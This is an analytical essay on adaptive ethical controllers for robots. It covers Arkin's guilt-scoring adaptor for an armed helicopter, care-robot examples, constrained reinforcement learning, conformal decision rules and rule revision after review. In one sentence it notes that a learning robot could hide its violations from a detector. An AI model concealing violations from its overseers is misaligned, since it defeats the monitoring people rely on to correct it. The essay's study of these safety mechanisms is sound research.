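The designer sorts the robot's weapons into classes of similar destructive power and gives each class its own threshold, with the lowest thresholds for the most destructive weapons. When the guilt score passes a class's threshold, the adaptor switches off every weapon in that class for the rest of the mission. If the score reaches its maximum, the adaptor switches off all the weapons. These thresholds are separate from θ, which the formula applies to each event before adding anything to the total.

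Arkin and colleagues don't give the thresholds for bombs and missiles, but limits on both can be inferred from the story. The bomb threshold must be below 57.75, because the first strike disabled the bombs. The missile threshold can't be below 57.75, because the missiles still worked in the second zone.

The final cut-off has its own rule:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

V_guilt is the current score, Max_guilt is the maximum, and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal responses that count as ethical. The symbol ∅ means that this set is empty. The rule doesn't ask whether the next target is legitimate or how small the predicted damage is, since no lethal response can pass while the set is empty. (As written, the rule needs a score above the maximum, whereas in the test mission reaching it was enough. Somebody has to choose one or the other.)

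During a mission the score can only rise, unless an operator overrides the adaptor. After the final cut-off, the robot stays disarmed until people have carried out the after-action review, even if the score later falls. A robot therefore can't regain the use of its bombs by flying for an hour without hurting anyone. This is a sensible precaution for a weapon, because an uneventful hour is weak evidence that the fault behind the deaths has gone away, especially if the robot had nothing to shoot at. However, mistaken detections also stay in the total. A score that fell over time would reduce this problem.

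Keeping one total for everything has a less obvious weakness. Arkin's group chose guilt over shame partly because guilt concerns a particular act, but once the adaptor has added an event to the total, the score doesn't show which act it was. If the helicopter had killed the two noncombatants with its chain gun, the adaptor would still have switched off the bombs first and the gun last. If the gun's bad aim had caused the deaths, the adaptor would have left the faulty weapon on and pushed the robot towards using it more.

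Taking away the most destructive weapon limits the damage from any fault, including an undiagnosed one, if the robot makes the same number of attacks with what it has left. But the governor already looks for the least damaging way to hit the target, so by its own estimates, having fewer weapons can never lead to a better option. Whether the adaptor helps then depends on how wrong those estimates were. An unexpected death gives some reason to distrust them, and a crude rule that doesn't use them may well do better. This seems to be the best argument for the design, but it is an argument about probabilities and would have to be tested.

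### How much depends on the numbers

The mission factor alone can determine whether the first strike has any consequences. The table below shows the same strike at each level of necessity. The missing thresholds are assumed to be 40 for bombs and 70 for missiles, which is consistent with the published mission.

| Military necessity of the mission | a | Score after the first strike | Weapons switched off | Identical strikes needed to reach 100 |
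|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | Bombs and missiles | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | Bombs | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | None | 3 |

On the high-priority mission, the robot kills two noncombatants it did not expect to kill, wrecks a building, and keeps flying with its bombs still available. It could do the same thing twice more before losing all its weapons.

Deaths that the robot predicted and the rules allowed add little to the guilt score at any level. A strike that causes two such deaths on the test mission adds at most 1.5 points, because only the component with a weight of 1 applies. At that rate, the score would reach its maximum after 67 strikes and 134 deaths. Even the 1.5 points are uncertain, because the group doesn't settle whether a correctly predicted death triggers the calculation.

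One objection is that the adaptor responds least on the missions where commanders will be most tempted to accept civilian deaths. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this in their description of the 0.5 setting: "Significant amounts of collateral damage are acceptable without large amounts of guilt accrual". One could defend this design on grounds of proportionality, since the laws of war also tie acceptable damage to the military gain.

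That defence doesn't really work for the two heavily weighted components, because they already take importance into account. They count only the harm beyond what the military necessity of the target allows. If a target justifies one civilian death and three civilians die, the excess is two. Multiplying that excess by 0.5 reduces the count again, this time for the importance of the mission.

A better reason to consider the mission's importance is that disarming a robot can also do harm, and more harm on an important mission. If the helicopter is protecting soldiers under attack, a false alarm that disables its weapons could get them killed. The designer should account for this by raising the thresholds and leaving the score alone. When θ and τ are zero, doubling every threshold has the same effect on the weapons as halving every score. But with raised thresholds, reviewers would later see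 that the strike scored 77, as it would have on any other mission, and that somebody had decided to tolerate it. With the group's formula, they see a score of 38.5, which makes the same deaths look half as bad.

The same factor, τ, also reduces the weight of complaints because it is part of β. An operator's complaint that counts for 20 points on a low-priority mission counts for 10 on a high-priority one.

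In response to concerns about the numbers, Arkin and colleagues say that all of them are illustrative placeholders, not recommendations for any real mission. They suggest that a designer could set the parameters by running simulations, or with a reinforcement learning mechanism, not yet developed, that would adjust them by trial and error. They also point out that the one-way rule only lets the robot become less destructive, and say that a robot able to "throw down one's arms" after an unexpected event is better than one that cannot.

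The first part of this reply addresses the values but not the structure. Replacing 0.5 with 0.9 would shrink the discount for important missions, but only a value of 1 would remove it. The second part is correct that no setting of the weights can give a weapon back, but this doesn't show that the adaptor is better than nothing. A commander who believes that the adaptor will catch mistakes may approve missions he would otherwise have refused, which could leave civilians worse off even though the mechanism only removes weapons.

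### What the simulation showed

Arkin's group ran several test scenarios in its mission simulator. In his final report to the Army, Arkin called the result a proof of concept, which is a fair description. The simulation showed that a program could turn a damage report into a score, switch off a class of weapons, and have the robot continue with its remaining weapons. It also showed that this could happen in stages, so one bad strike need not end the mission.

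The published mission did not show that the adaptor saves lives, because noncombatants died in the second zone even after the adaptor's first restriction had removed the bombs. The adaptor would certainly have prevented any attacks after the second, but the mission had no third target. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* complains more generally that such software activates only after the weapon has committed an atrocity, though it concedes that guilt works the same way in people. This complaint applies to any form of adaptation, and the answer is to have a good governor as well. Still, the adaptor's benefit has to come from later strikes, and a two-strike mission provides little evidence about those.

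The published account includes no field trial and no comparison condition, which the group would have needed to measure the adaptor's benefit. The group could have run the same few hundred randomly varied missions with the adaptor on, with it off, and with something simpler, such as a rule that disarms the robot after any unexpected death, then counted the dead and the missed targets in each condition. Even then, the arbitrary weights would have made the results hard to interpret. The group had also not built the after-action part of the adaptor.

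Nobody appears to have published a version of this adaptor that runs on a physical robot. In his later paper on moral emotions, Arkin still cites the simulation results and says he hopes to extend the work to the care of children and the elderly. Other researchers have since given simulated agents something they call guilt, but they mostly use it to change what the agents learn or prefer, not to take options away.

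*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026), the most relevant of these projects, addresses the arbitrary weights by basing the size of its guilt penalty on a dataset of how people feel when their own choice harms a partner. The penalty is added to the reward for two learning agents that have to cooperate. After training, the agents had a "safe rate" of 45.9%, compared with 48.4% for people in the social version of the task. They matched people's choices more closely than agents trained with no guilt, with a fixed penalty, or with a penalty for the partner's full loss. So a designer can derive a guilt weight from measurements and test it against alternatives, neither of which Arkin's group did. But human guilt may not be the right target, because people in a laboratory game choose between modest outcomes, and the amount of guilt that suits such a game may be far too little for a machine that lifts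 patients or drops bombs.

Other simulations include the wish to put things right, a part of guilt that the adaptor left out. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), agents run by language models took power from a forbidden grid when they ran short. Some had a simulated hormone, labelled cortisol, which represented guilt and rose after they took the power. These agents apologised, invited the others to a discussion and tried to hand over some of their own power, which agents without the hormone did not do. One of the transfers failed because the agent was in the wrong place. An adaptor that only removes options could not have prompted these attempts at repair, and might have made them harder by removing an action they required.

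Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* describes a simulation with 900 players, each assigned one of six strategies. Under one strategy, a player that had acted selfishly lost points as a guilt penalty until it cooperated again, but only if it learned that its partner was also losing points for selfish behaviour. In Arkin's design, by contrast, better behaviour during the mission does not lower the guilt score.

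### When a care robot stops helping

Arkin and Ulam believed the method could be moved to eldercare. As an example, suppose a hospital gives a care robot a guilt score, with invented weights of 2 points for any injury and 40 for each injury worse than the patient's care plan allows. The hospital sets the mission factor to 1, and θ and τ to zero. Instead of losing weapon classes, the robot loses fast motion above 40 points and lifting above 80.

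The robot bruises the man's forearm while lifting him, which scores 2 + 40 = 42, and it loses fast motion. Ten minutes later it moves slowly to the next patient and grips her with the same 32 newtons. If she bruises too, the score reaches 84 and the robot stops lifting. The adaptor works as its designers specified, but fast motion didn't cause the first bruise, and the adaptor disables lifting only after a second patient is hurt. If each ability had its own score and lifting had a threshold of 40, the robot would stop lifting after the first bruise and keep fast motion.

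The robot's abilities also lack the fairly natural order that weapons have, from most to least destructive. Fast motion may be the most dangerous thing the robot does in a crowded corridor, but the robot needs it most when somebody is about to fall. Suppose a patient 1.5 metres away starts to slide off his bed and will hit the floor in two seconds. At 1 metre per second the robot reaches him in 1.5 seconds, but if the adaptor has limited it to 0.3 metres per second, it takes 5 seconds.

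Anderson and Anderson (2019), in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, give a case in which the right action is itself harmful. A robot looking after a young child might correctly push the child down, and hurt him, to stop him running into the street in front of a speeding car. The push has to be fast and forceful, so a robot that had lost fast motion because it caused some bruises earlier in the week could not do it.

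Robohub's *experiments designing an ethical robot* describes a small-scale test of something like this with two real robots. One played a human heading for a virtual hole in the floor, marked as a square. The other normally avoided collisions, but its ethical rule let it risk one when the "human" would otherwise come to harm, and the experiment worked. If an adaptor had already removed every movement that risked a collision, the rescue would have been impossible.

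Emergencies are not the only problem, because ordinary help matters too. The earlier example gave the firm grip a 30% chance of causing a bruise and the softer grip 5%. Suppose that a man whom nobody lifts has a 2% chance of trying to get up alone and falling, and that a fall is as bad as 20 bruises. The expected harm for each request, measured in bruises, is then:

| What happens | Expected harm |
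|---|---|
| The robot lifts with the firm grip | 0.30 |
| The robot lifts with the softer grip | 0.05 |
| The robot doesn't lift, and no nurse is available | 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 |
| The robot doesn't lift, and a nurse comes in time nine times out of ten | 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04 |

These figures are also invented, and they assume that the nurse never hurts anyone, but they show that the same restriction can be good on one shift and bad on the next. During the day, when a nurse nearly always comes, switching off lifting is slightly better than even the softer grip. At night, when nobody is around, it is worse than letting the robot keep using the firm grip that causes the bruises. Switching off lifting is better than the softer grip only if a nurse comes more than 87.5% of the time, and better than the firm grip only if one comes more than 25% of the time.

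A rule that removes lifting at 80 points counts the harm that the robot has caused but ignores the harm that its help prevents. This omission matters less for a weapon, which can always hold its fire, although doing so can endanger soldiers who were relying on the helicopter for cover. In care, the omission is hard to defend. Anderson and Anderson's example of a useful machine is an assistant for a person who wants to stay at home when no trained human is available, so there would be no nurse to take over the lifting.

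To reduce the damage, designers could have the robot call a nurse before it gives up an ability, and keep the ability until someone answers. The robot could also give up routine uses first and keep fast motion for emergencies, although this means trusting it to recognise an emergency soon after it has misjudged something else. And a restriction should never take effect halfway through an action. The helicopter loses its bombs between attacks, but a care robot's score might cross 80 while it is lifting a patient, for instance because a nurse has just reported an old bruise. The robot then has to put the patient down safely before it loses the ability to lift.

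## Parameters that tighten after a violation and relax again

If a care robot's guilt score can only rise, a false alarm in the morning still restricts the robot in the evening. Researchers in machine learning and control engineering have developed feedback rules that avoid this by making the robot more cautious after a violation and relaxing the restrictions while it behaves well. Most of them write about costs, risks and safety limits rather than ethics, and a "violation" in their experiments may be a joint that moves too fast or an item that a gripper drops. But the arithmetic is the same whatever counts as a violation, so a rule that limits dropped items could also limit bruises to patients.

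Most of these rules need a violation budget, which is the average rate or cost of violations that the designers allow. The robot tightens its behaviour when violations exceed the budget and relaxes it when they stay below.

### Penalty weights in constrained reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, software improves by trial and error, shifting towards actions that earn more reward. In the constrained version, the designer also defines a cost and a budget for it, and wants the highest average reward that keeps the average cost within the budget. A common method is to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and to update the penalty weight λ after each batch of practice:

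λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − budget))

Here the cost is the average over the last batch, and η is a step size. λ rises if the cost was above the budget and falls if it was below. A higher λ penalizes violations more heavily in the next batch. The maximum keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the robot for violations.

Suppose the care robot practises in simulation with the two grips from the earlier example, the firm one that bruises 30% of patients and the softer one that bruises 5%. The firm grip is quicker, and the designer values the saved time at 0.3 points per lift. The budget is a 10% bruise rate, η is 1 and λ starts at 0. The robot uses the firm grip as long as λ × (0.30 − 0.05) is no more than 0.3, which means until λ passes 1.2. Each firm batch raises λ by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. After seven batches λ is 1.4 and the robot switches to the softer grip, which lowers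 λ by 0.05 per batch. Four batches later λ is back at 1.2, so the robot uses the firm grip for one batch and λ returns to 1.4. From then on one batch in five is firm, and the average bruise rate is (0.30 + 4 × 0.05)/5 = 10%, which equals the budget.

The robot in this example never settles on one grip. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) observed similar swings in training and traced them to the way λ adds up past errors. Control engineers call this integral control, and it tends to overshoot. They added two terms, one based on the current excess and the other on how fast the cost is changing, which damped the swings and greatly reduced violations.

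In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied a rule of this kind to a robot arm that pushes a gear onto a shaft and meshes its teeth. A violation was any contact force above 15 newtons, and the budget was a violation rate of 0.2%. They combined the λ update with a second penalty that grows with the square of any excess over this budget. They trained the controller in simulation and then ran it on a real arm without further training. It succeeded in 80% of 20 hardware tests, compared with 30% for the same learning method without a constraint. In the successful trials, the average peak force fell from 53.4 newtons without the constraint to 28.7 with it, and to 21.5 in a version with a damping term.

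Even 21.5 newtons is above the 15-newton limit. A short spike could still fit within the budget, but the group's hardware results give peak forces, not the share of time above the limit. The other controller in the hardware comparison had no force constraint, so the comparison is better evidence for having a constraint than for this way of adjusting λ. In simulation, where the group compared several constrained methods, an ordinary λ rule also met the limits on every task.

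More important for ethical adaptation, λ stopped changing when training ended. Only simulated violations changed it, so a real arm that pressed too hard would press just as hard the next time. Ding and colleagues say their constraints are soft and that performance on the real robot depends heavily on an accurate simulation.

A robot can keep updating λ while it works. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) train a controller that takes λ as an input along with the sensor readings, so it can respond suitably to each value. During operation, λ starts at zero and changes after every block of steps. They prove that the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them with some margin, the measured quantities are bounded, and each block's average is an unbiased estimate.

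They also show that for some tasks no fixed weights work. For example, if the designer fixes λ at 1.3, the robot always uses the softer grip, and at 1.1 it always uses the firm grip and bruises 30% of its patients. The robot can mix the two grips to meet the 10% budget only if λ keeps changing.

Such a rule can also use people's corrections. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, trained real robots to plug in a phone charger, hang up a snack packet and align a piece of cloth, while a person could take over at any time. From these takeovers, a separate model learned to predict how a person would correct each proposed movement. The penalty weight rose in situations where the robot strayed too far from the predicted correction and fell where it stayed close. The limit on straying was tight where people's corrections were consistent and loose where they varied. Across these tasks and a simulated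 one, the robots succeeded 91.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for an earlier method that also used human corrections, and needed less intervention (30.5% against 49.0%). Although the people were correcting clumsy movements rather than misconduct, a nurse who guides a gripper to a gentler hold gives the robot much the same information.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, are an exception because they call their work ethical. Their cost is an "ethical risk" that combines the probability of a collision with the severity of the harm, and it covers pedestrians, cyclists and other road users as well as the car itself. They use the standard penalty rule. In tests on recorded traffic, they report less ethical risk than with their baseline methods. So a safety rule and an ethical rule may differ only in what the designer counts as a cost.

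### Conformal Decision Theory

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust behaviour during operation with an even simpler rule:

λ ← λ + η(ε − loss)

This λ measures boldness, so a violation lowers it. The loss is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot observes after each decision, and ε is the violation budget. To use λ, the robot needs a set of possible decisions ordered from cautious to bold, such as a range of speeds or grips.

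Suppose η = 0.1, ε = 0.05, and the loss is 1 for a lift that causes a bruise and 0 for a clean lift. A bruise changes λ by 0.1 × (0.05 − 1) = −0.095, and a clean lift changes it by 0.1 × 0.05 = +0.005. It therefore takes 19 clean lifts to return λ to its value before the bruise. One bruise in 20 lifts is 5%, which is the budget ε.

This balance is also the core of the proof. Adding up all the updates and rearranging gives

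average loss after t steps = ε + (λ₁ − λₜ₊₁)/(ηt)

where λ₁ is the starting value. The average can stay well above ε only if λ keeps falling, and the theorem's main assumption rules that out. The assumption, which Lekeufack and colleagues call being eventually safe, is that there is some cautious level λ_safe and some number of steps K such that, whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps, the average loss over those steps is no more than ε. If λ also starts no lower than λ_safe − η, then for every t from K onwards

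average loss ≤ ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t

The theorem assumes nothing about how people behave or how good the robot's predictions are. It holds even if an adversary chooses the events.

With λ₁ = 1, λ_safe = 0 and K = 1, the bound for the care robot is 0.05 + 11/t. That allows at most 61 bruises in 1,000 lifts and 16 in 100. The guarantee is useful only over the long run, because the bound allows all of the first 11 lifts to end in a bruise.

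The assumption that the robot is eventually safe is also hard for a care robot to meet, because it has to hold for every possible sequence of events. A softer grip that bruises 5% of patients at random doesn't meet it, since the robot could by chance bruise several patients in a row. Refusing to lift does meet it if the loss counts only bruises from the robot's grip. So the proof may apply only if the robot is allowed to refuse, which was the worst option on a night shift in the earlier example.

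The navigation experiment used a video from the Stanford Drone Dataset, a collection of overhead recordings of people. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area while the pedestrians followed their recorded paths. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot's planner avoided people, to keep the average distance to the nearest person at 2 metres or more. In this experiment the group reversed the sign, so a higher λ meant more caution. The step sizes are so large because λ was also on a different scale.

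| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m |
| Avoids calibrated regions where people may go (η = 0.1) | 24.7 s | Yes | 0.79 m |
| Conformal rule, η = 50 | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m |
| Conformal rule, η = 100 | 17.4 s | No | 1.14 m |
| Conformal rule, η = 1,000 | 16.2 s | No | 1.27 m |
| Always at its most cautious | Never arrives | No | 2.27 m |

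With a large enough step size, the conformal robot crossed without a collision and faster than the planner that avoided whole regions. That planner reacted to any bad prediction, even one about a distant pedestrian, and often had no path left. With a step size of η = 50, the conformal robot adapted too slowly and hit someone. The theorem limits an average, so it doesn't rule out a single collision. Even in the fastest safe run, the nearest person was less than 2 metres away for at least a tenth of the time, although the average distance was 3.6 metres. These results come from one scene with one starting point and one goal.

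In a second simulation, a robot picked items off a conveyor belt while the rule controlled the belt's speed, with a limit of 5% on failed grasps. Over 1,000 runs, the average failure rate stayed within the limit, and the robot grasped about as many items as one given the best permissible speed in advance. *CoCoNav* (2026) has since adapted a related feedback rule to robots that move through crowds. This rule adjusts the margin of error around predicted paths and has a similar long-run bound.

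### Mechanical Conscience

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, are explicit about the moral purpose of their design, and they present it as an extension of Arkin's ethical governor. Each norm has a function φ that is zero or positive when the robot complies and negative when it doesn't, with a larger negative value for a worse violation. The total violation cost is

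Ψ = Σ αᵢ max(0, −φᵢ)

where αᵢ is the weight of norm i. If the care robot grips with 32 newtons, the limit is 25 and the weight is 1, the grip contributes 7. If the robot has also left the door open while undressing the patient, and the designers give that a severity of 1 and a weight of 5, Ψ is 12. A further term can raise the cost when the robot is unsure whether an action is acceptable.

A filter between the controller and the motors then replaces the proposed action u₀ with the action u that minimises

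(u − u₀)² + ηΨ(u)

The squared term keeps the new action close to the proposed one, and η is now the strength of the correction. For the grip alone, the filter reduces the proposed 32 newtons to 32 − η/2, stopping at the limit of 25. With η = 4, the robot grips with 30 newtons, which is still a violation. Reaching the limit takes η = 14, or η = 40 if the controller proposes 45 newtons. The filter therefore reduces violations but doesn't necessarily remove them, and larger proposed violations need a stronger correction.

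Mechanical guilt is the discounted sum of these costs:

G = Σ γᵗ Ψₜ

where t counts steps from the start and γ is a number between 0 and 1. No term is negative, so G never falls. As written, the discount also gives the most weight to the earliest violations. With γ = 0.9, a violation of 7 adds 7 points at the start but only 0.85 points twenty steps later. A running score that multiplied the old total by γ before adding each new violation would do the opposite and fade with time, which seems closer to what an overseer would want.

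The filter also doesn't use G. It corrects the current action with a fixed η, so a robot with a long record of violations gets the same correction as one with a clean record. Batzorig and colleagues offer mechanical guilt as a measure for human overseers to audit, and they note that people can change the settings while the system runs. On its own, their design is closer to a governor than to an adaptor. A designer could turn it into an adaptor by making η rise with recent guilt and fall again afterwards.

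The paper proves three propositions:

- Ψ is zero exactly when the robot satisfies every norm (if every norm has a positive weight).
- A best correction always exists, provided that the set of possible actions is closed and bounded and the φ functions are continuous.
- Suppose a planner maximises expected reward minus β times Ψ over a number of future steps. Then raising β never increases the expected guilt of the best plan.

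These results are correct but modest and follow quickly from the definitions. None of them limits how many violations occur, and the last one applies to a planner that finds the best plan, which real planners rarely do. Batzorig and colleagues define long-term success as expected guilt approaching zero, but guilt is a sum that never falls, so it can approach zero only if the robot never commits a violation.

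The main illustration is a simulation of four agents that cross a shared workspace to reach separate goals. Over 200 episodes, agents came too close to each other in 18.7% of time steps without the filter. A filter that used only each agent's own norms barely helped (17.9%). Adding a norm about the distance between pairs of agents reduced the rate to 3.1%, and adding a norm against group deadlock reduced it to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from the distance norm, so an ordinary collision-avoidance method might have done as well.

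The group says its next priorities are to compare the method with rivals, including ethical governors, and to test it on physical robots. It also says the method is limited by its assumption that somebody can write each norm as a function. That is easy for a force limit but much harder for something like respect for a patient's dignity.

### Compared with a score that never falls

A score that never falls can be seen as a feedback rule with a budget of zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that under a zero budget the penalty weight in constrained reinforcement learning can only increase, because the cost is never below the budget. (This Wagner is not Arkin's co-author.) A designer who wants the score or weight to be able to fall again therefore has to accept a budget above zero.

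A robot with a budget can tolerate false alarms. The detector in the earlier example raised an alarm, usually a false one, about once every 92 acts. Under the conformal rule with ε = 0.05, the robot recovers from each alarm within 19 clean acts, long before the next one is expected.

This works only if the budget is larger than the false-alarm rate. If the hospital sets ε to 0.005, recovery takes 199 clean acts, but false alarms come every 92. The robot then becomes steadily more cautious even if it never breaks a norm. A noisy detector can therefore force designers to choose a larger budget than they would otherwise accept. Missed violations cause the opposite problem, because each one counts as a clean act and makes the robot slightly less cautious. If the detector misses half of all bruises, a robot that appears to meet a 5% budget may actually bruise 10% of its patients, and a robot that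 learns could make this worse by hiding violations.

Conformal Decision Theory has the strongest proof of the three, but it limits the rate of harm, not the total. In the example above, the bound allows 61 bruises in 1,000 lifts and 511 in 10,000. A score that never falls, combined with a final cut-off, limits the total because the robot eventually loses the ability to cause that kind of harm. A limit on the total is surely better for deaths, but a limit on the rate makes more sense for bruises, since a robot that works for ten years will cause some.

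A guilt score also differs morally from λ because it keeps some record of the harm, whereas λ returns to its old value after 19 clean lifts. The robot will then treat the next patient with thin skin exactly as it treated the first. The rule does not identify the cause of the bruise, so the hospital would need to keep a separate log for whoever reviews the event and revises the rules.

### The dispute over the budget

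The central objection to these rules is that a budget makes some violations acceptable in advance. A hospital that sets ε to 0.05 has decided to accept one bruise in every 20 lifts. Wagner and colleagues argue that where any violation would be a disaster, there is "no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of catastrophic failure". They accept budgets for things like battery use and wear, but want a limit of zero for collisions with people.

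They also found that learners tend to use up whatever budget they get. When they raised the cost limit for existing methods from 0 to 15 in simulated tasks, the robots became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward. Similarly, the care robot had a grip that bruised only 5% of patients, but it used its other grip just often enough to bruise 10%.

The conformal rule can push a robot towards its budget even when this brings no benefit. Each step without harm raises λ and makes the robot a little bolder, so λ keeps rising until the robot harms someone. Designers can prevent this by capping λ at the level that people approved at the start, so that the robot can return to that level after a violation but never exceed it. A cap above λ_safe preserves the upper bound on the average loss, because it only cancels some of the increases in λ.

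An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose the robot lifts 20 patients a day, and 19 of them have healthy skin. It could bruise the one frail patient every day and still meet a 5% budget exactly. A separate λ for each patient would help, but the robot would take longer to learn about each one.

The argument for a budget is that robots often can't avoid violations entirely. Wagner and colleagues designed their method for zero violations, and on one task it completed 100% of episodes without one. On two of the harder tasks, in which simulated robots had to reach a goal among many hazards, it did so in only 66% and 68% of episodes. They recommend adding safeguards when the robot is deployed. In the care example, even the softer grip causes some bruises, so a hospital that lets the robot lift at all has accepted some rate of bruising. A written budget at least makes that decision visible.

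A budget can also help a robot plan. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines a situation as safe if some course of action would keep the expected future cost within the budget. A budget of zero gives the usual strict definition. With a small positive budget, the robot can distinguish a risk it can still contain from a situation where even its best option would exceed the limit.

A sensible compromise is to set budgets for minor harms and prohibit severe ones outright. The governor could block any grip above 60 newtons, whatever the value of λ, while a feedback rule adjusts the grip below that limit. Several recent projects add a layer of hard limits. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training with penalties makes safety a soft goal, and adds explicit constraints that apply while the robot is running. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies*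 (2024) combines the conformal rule with control barrier functions, which are conditions on each action meant to keep a robot out of unsafe states. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates from camera images which situations are safe. The robot pursues its task in those situations, and near their limits it concentrates on returning to safer ones. Compared with SafeVLA, an earlier method based on penalty weights, this approach reduced the penalty for violations by 57% on average and also improved task success.

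The compromise still requires accepting some risk, partly because *ShieldVLA*'s safe region is itself a learned estimate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that methods that enforce safety during operation still depend on an accurate model of the situation, which is hard to get when a robot handles things by touch. A governor also can't rule out the outcome the hospital wants to prevent, because it can only prohibit actions. If it blocks every grip above 60 newtons, a brittle bone could still break at 50.

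## Reviewing the event and rewriting the rules

Suppose a hospital gives its care robot the rule "do not enter an occupied bathroom". A man falls in a bathroom and calls for help. The robot hears him from the corridor but stays outside because the bathroom is occupied. A nurse finds him forty minutes later.

Adjusting the control parameters wouldn't have helped him. A gentler grip, a lower speed limit or a higher penalty weight changes how the robot acts, and here it didn't act at all. A guilt score would have made things worse, since it can only take actions away. The rule itself is wrong, because whoever wrote it was thinking about privacy and forgot about falls.

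The robot would probably not detect a problem either. It obeyed every rule in the constraint set C, so its log contains no violation. It also caused no harm that it could compare with the harm it predicted. A nurse, the man or his family would have to complain before a review could start.

### After-action review in Arkin's design

Arkin described his ethical architecture in a 2007 technical report, *Governing Lethal Behavior*, and again in a book published in May 2009. The technical report's recommendations, which Arkin lists in his final report to the Army, include the adaptor.

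Arkin and colleagues later wrote that, in the after-action review, reviewers would look for the causes of the guilt that the robot built up, and their findings could lead to new prohibitions in C. An operator who overrode the adaptor during the mission must have explicitly accepted responsibility for doing so, and must submit to an external review.

In the same overview, they write that they had designed this component but not yet built it. In his final report, Arkin had called the architecture's implementation and testing complete, but he presumably meant only the parts that ran in the simulator.

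The overview mentions only one kind of change to the rules, adding prohibitions, which is appropriate for a weapon. After the strike that killed two civilians, for example, reviewers might conclude that the helicopter's damage estimates are unreliable near buildings and forbid it to drop bombs within 200 metres of one. If they are wrong about the cause, the new rule will prevent some attacks on legitimate targets but cause no extra harm to civilians.

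A new prohibition can't help the man in the bathroom, because an existing prohibition kept the robot out. A new obligation wouldn't help either, because Arkin's governor tests prohibitions first and would stop the robot at the door before considering any duty to help people who have fallen. The reviewers would have to change the logical form of the existing prohibition from "bathroom occupied" to something like "bathroom occupied AND NOT occupant has fallen". The format of C allows this, but the edit permits something that the old rule forbade.

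### Feedback that comes with a reason

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz et al., 2024) presents a method that can create such an exception without changing the old rule's wording. A "moral judge", which can be a person or a program, watches the robot and objects when it fails in a duty. Each objection consists of the duty φ that the robot should have fulfilled and the reason X for it. In the bathroom case, the nurse's objection would be "you should have gone in, because he had fallen".

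The method uses a logic of reasons by the philosopher John Horty. Each rule has the form X → φ, meaning that the fact X is a reason to do φ. These are default rules, so a more important rule can defeat them, and a ranking records which rules are more important. The robot may start with no rules at all. At each step it does the following:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts that hold at the moment and finds the rules that these facts trigger.
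2. It checks whether any single next action would satisfy all the triggered rules. If none would, it records that the duties conflict.
3. It chooses a consistent set of rules to follow, S*. A rule drops out if it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If neither of two conflicting rules outranks the other, the robot picks one at random.
4. It discards every action that doesn't fit the rules in S*, and its ordinary controller chooses among the rest.
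5. If the judge objects, the robot adds the rule X → φ, unless it already has it, and ranks this rule above every rule in S*.

Before the accident, the care robot has one relevant rule, "occupied → stay out". When the man falls, the facts are "occupied" and "fallen", but only the first triggers a rule, so S* contains just that rule and the robot waits. After the nurse objects, the robot adds "fallen → go in" and ranks it above "occupied → stay out". The next time somebody falls, both rules apply and conflict, so the robot follows the higher-ranked one and goes in. When nobody has fallen, it stays out as before.

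The width of the exception depends on the reason the judge gives, which must be a fact the robot can label. If its software can recognise a call for help but has no label for a fall, the nurse can only teach it "calls for help → go in", which wouldn't help someone who is unconscious.

The last step can also teach the robot more than the judge intended. Suppose the robot was also following a rule to stay within call of a frail woman in the same room when the man fell. Going into the bathroom wouldn't have broken that rule, since the bathroom was next to her bed. But the rule was in S*, so the new rule now outranks it. If somebody later falls at the far end of the ward, the robot will leave the woman, although nobody has considered whether it should.

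People may also disagree. If one nurse ranks privacy above a suspected fall and another does the opposite, the ranking can't reflect both opinions. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and propose a judge made of fixed, consistent rules for the first implementation.

### The method in a simulation

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built that first version and tested it in a grid world where an agent has to carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. If the agent steps onto a square where somebody is standing, it can push that person into the water, and people in the water drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. The agent therefore has to learn two duties, rescuing people and not pushing them. The judge, a program, taught it to put rescue first when the two conflict.

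The agent first trained separate neural networks to deliver parcels, rescue people and predict which moves would push someone. After 100 episodes of feedback, it had learned both duties and the ranking. It delivered the parcel in all 1,000 test runs. Somebody fell into the water in 631 of them, and the agent rescued someone in each of those runs. It also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always when its duties conflicted.

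Those 44 pushes seem to have been unnecessary. Dargasz also trained a comparison agent by an existing method, which adds up rewards for delivering the parcel and for behaving morally. In its 1,000 runs somebody fell into the water 874 times, and it made all the rescues without pushing anyone. When a person blocked the bridge, it waited for them to move on, which took one time step, and still reached the swimmer in time. (It had more rescues to make because the reason-based agent had often finished its delivery before anybody fell in.)

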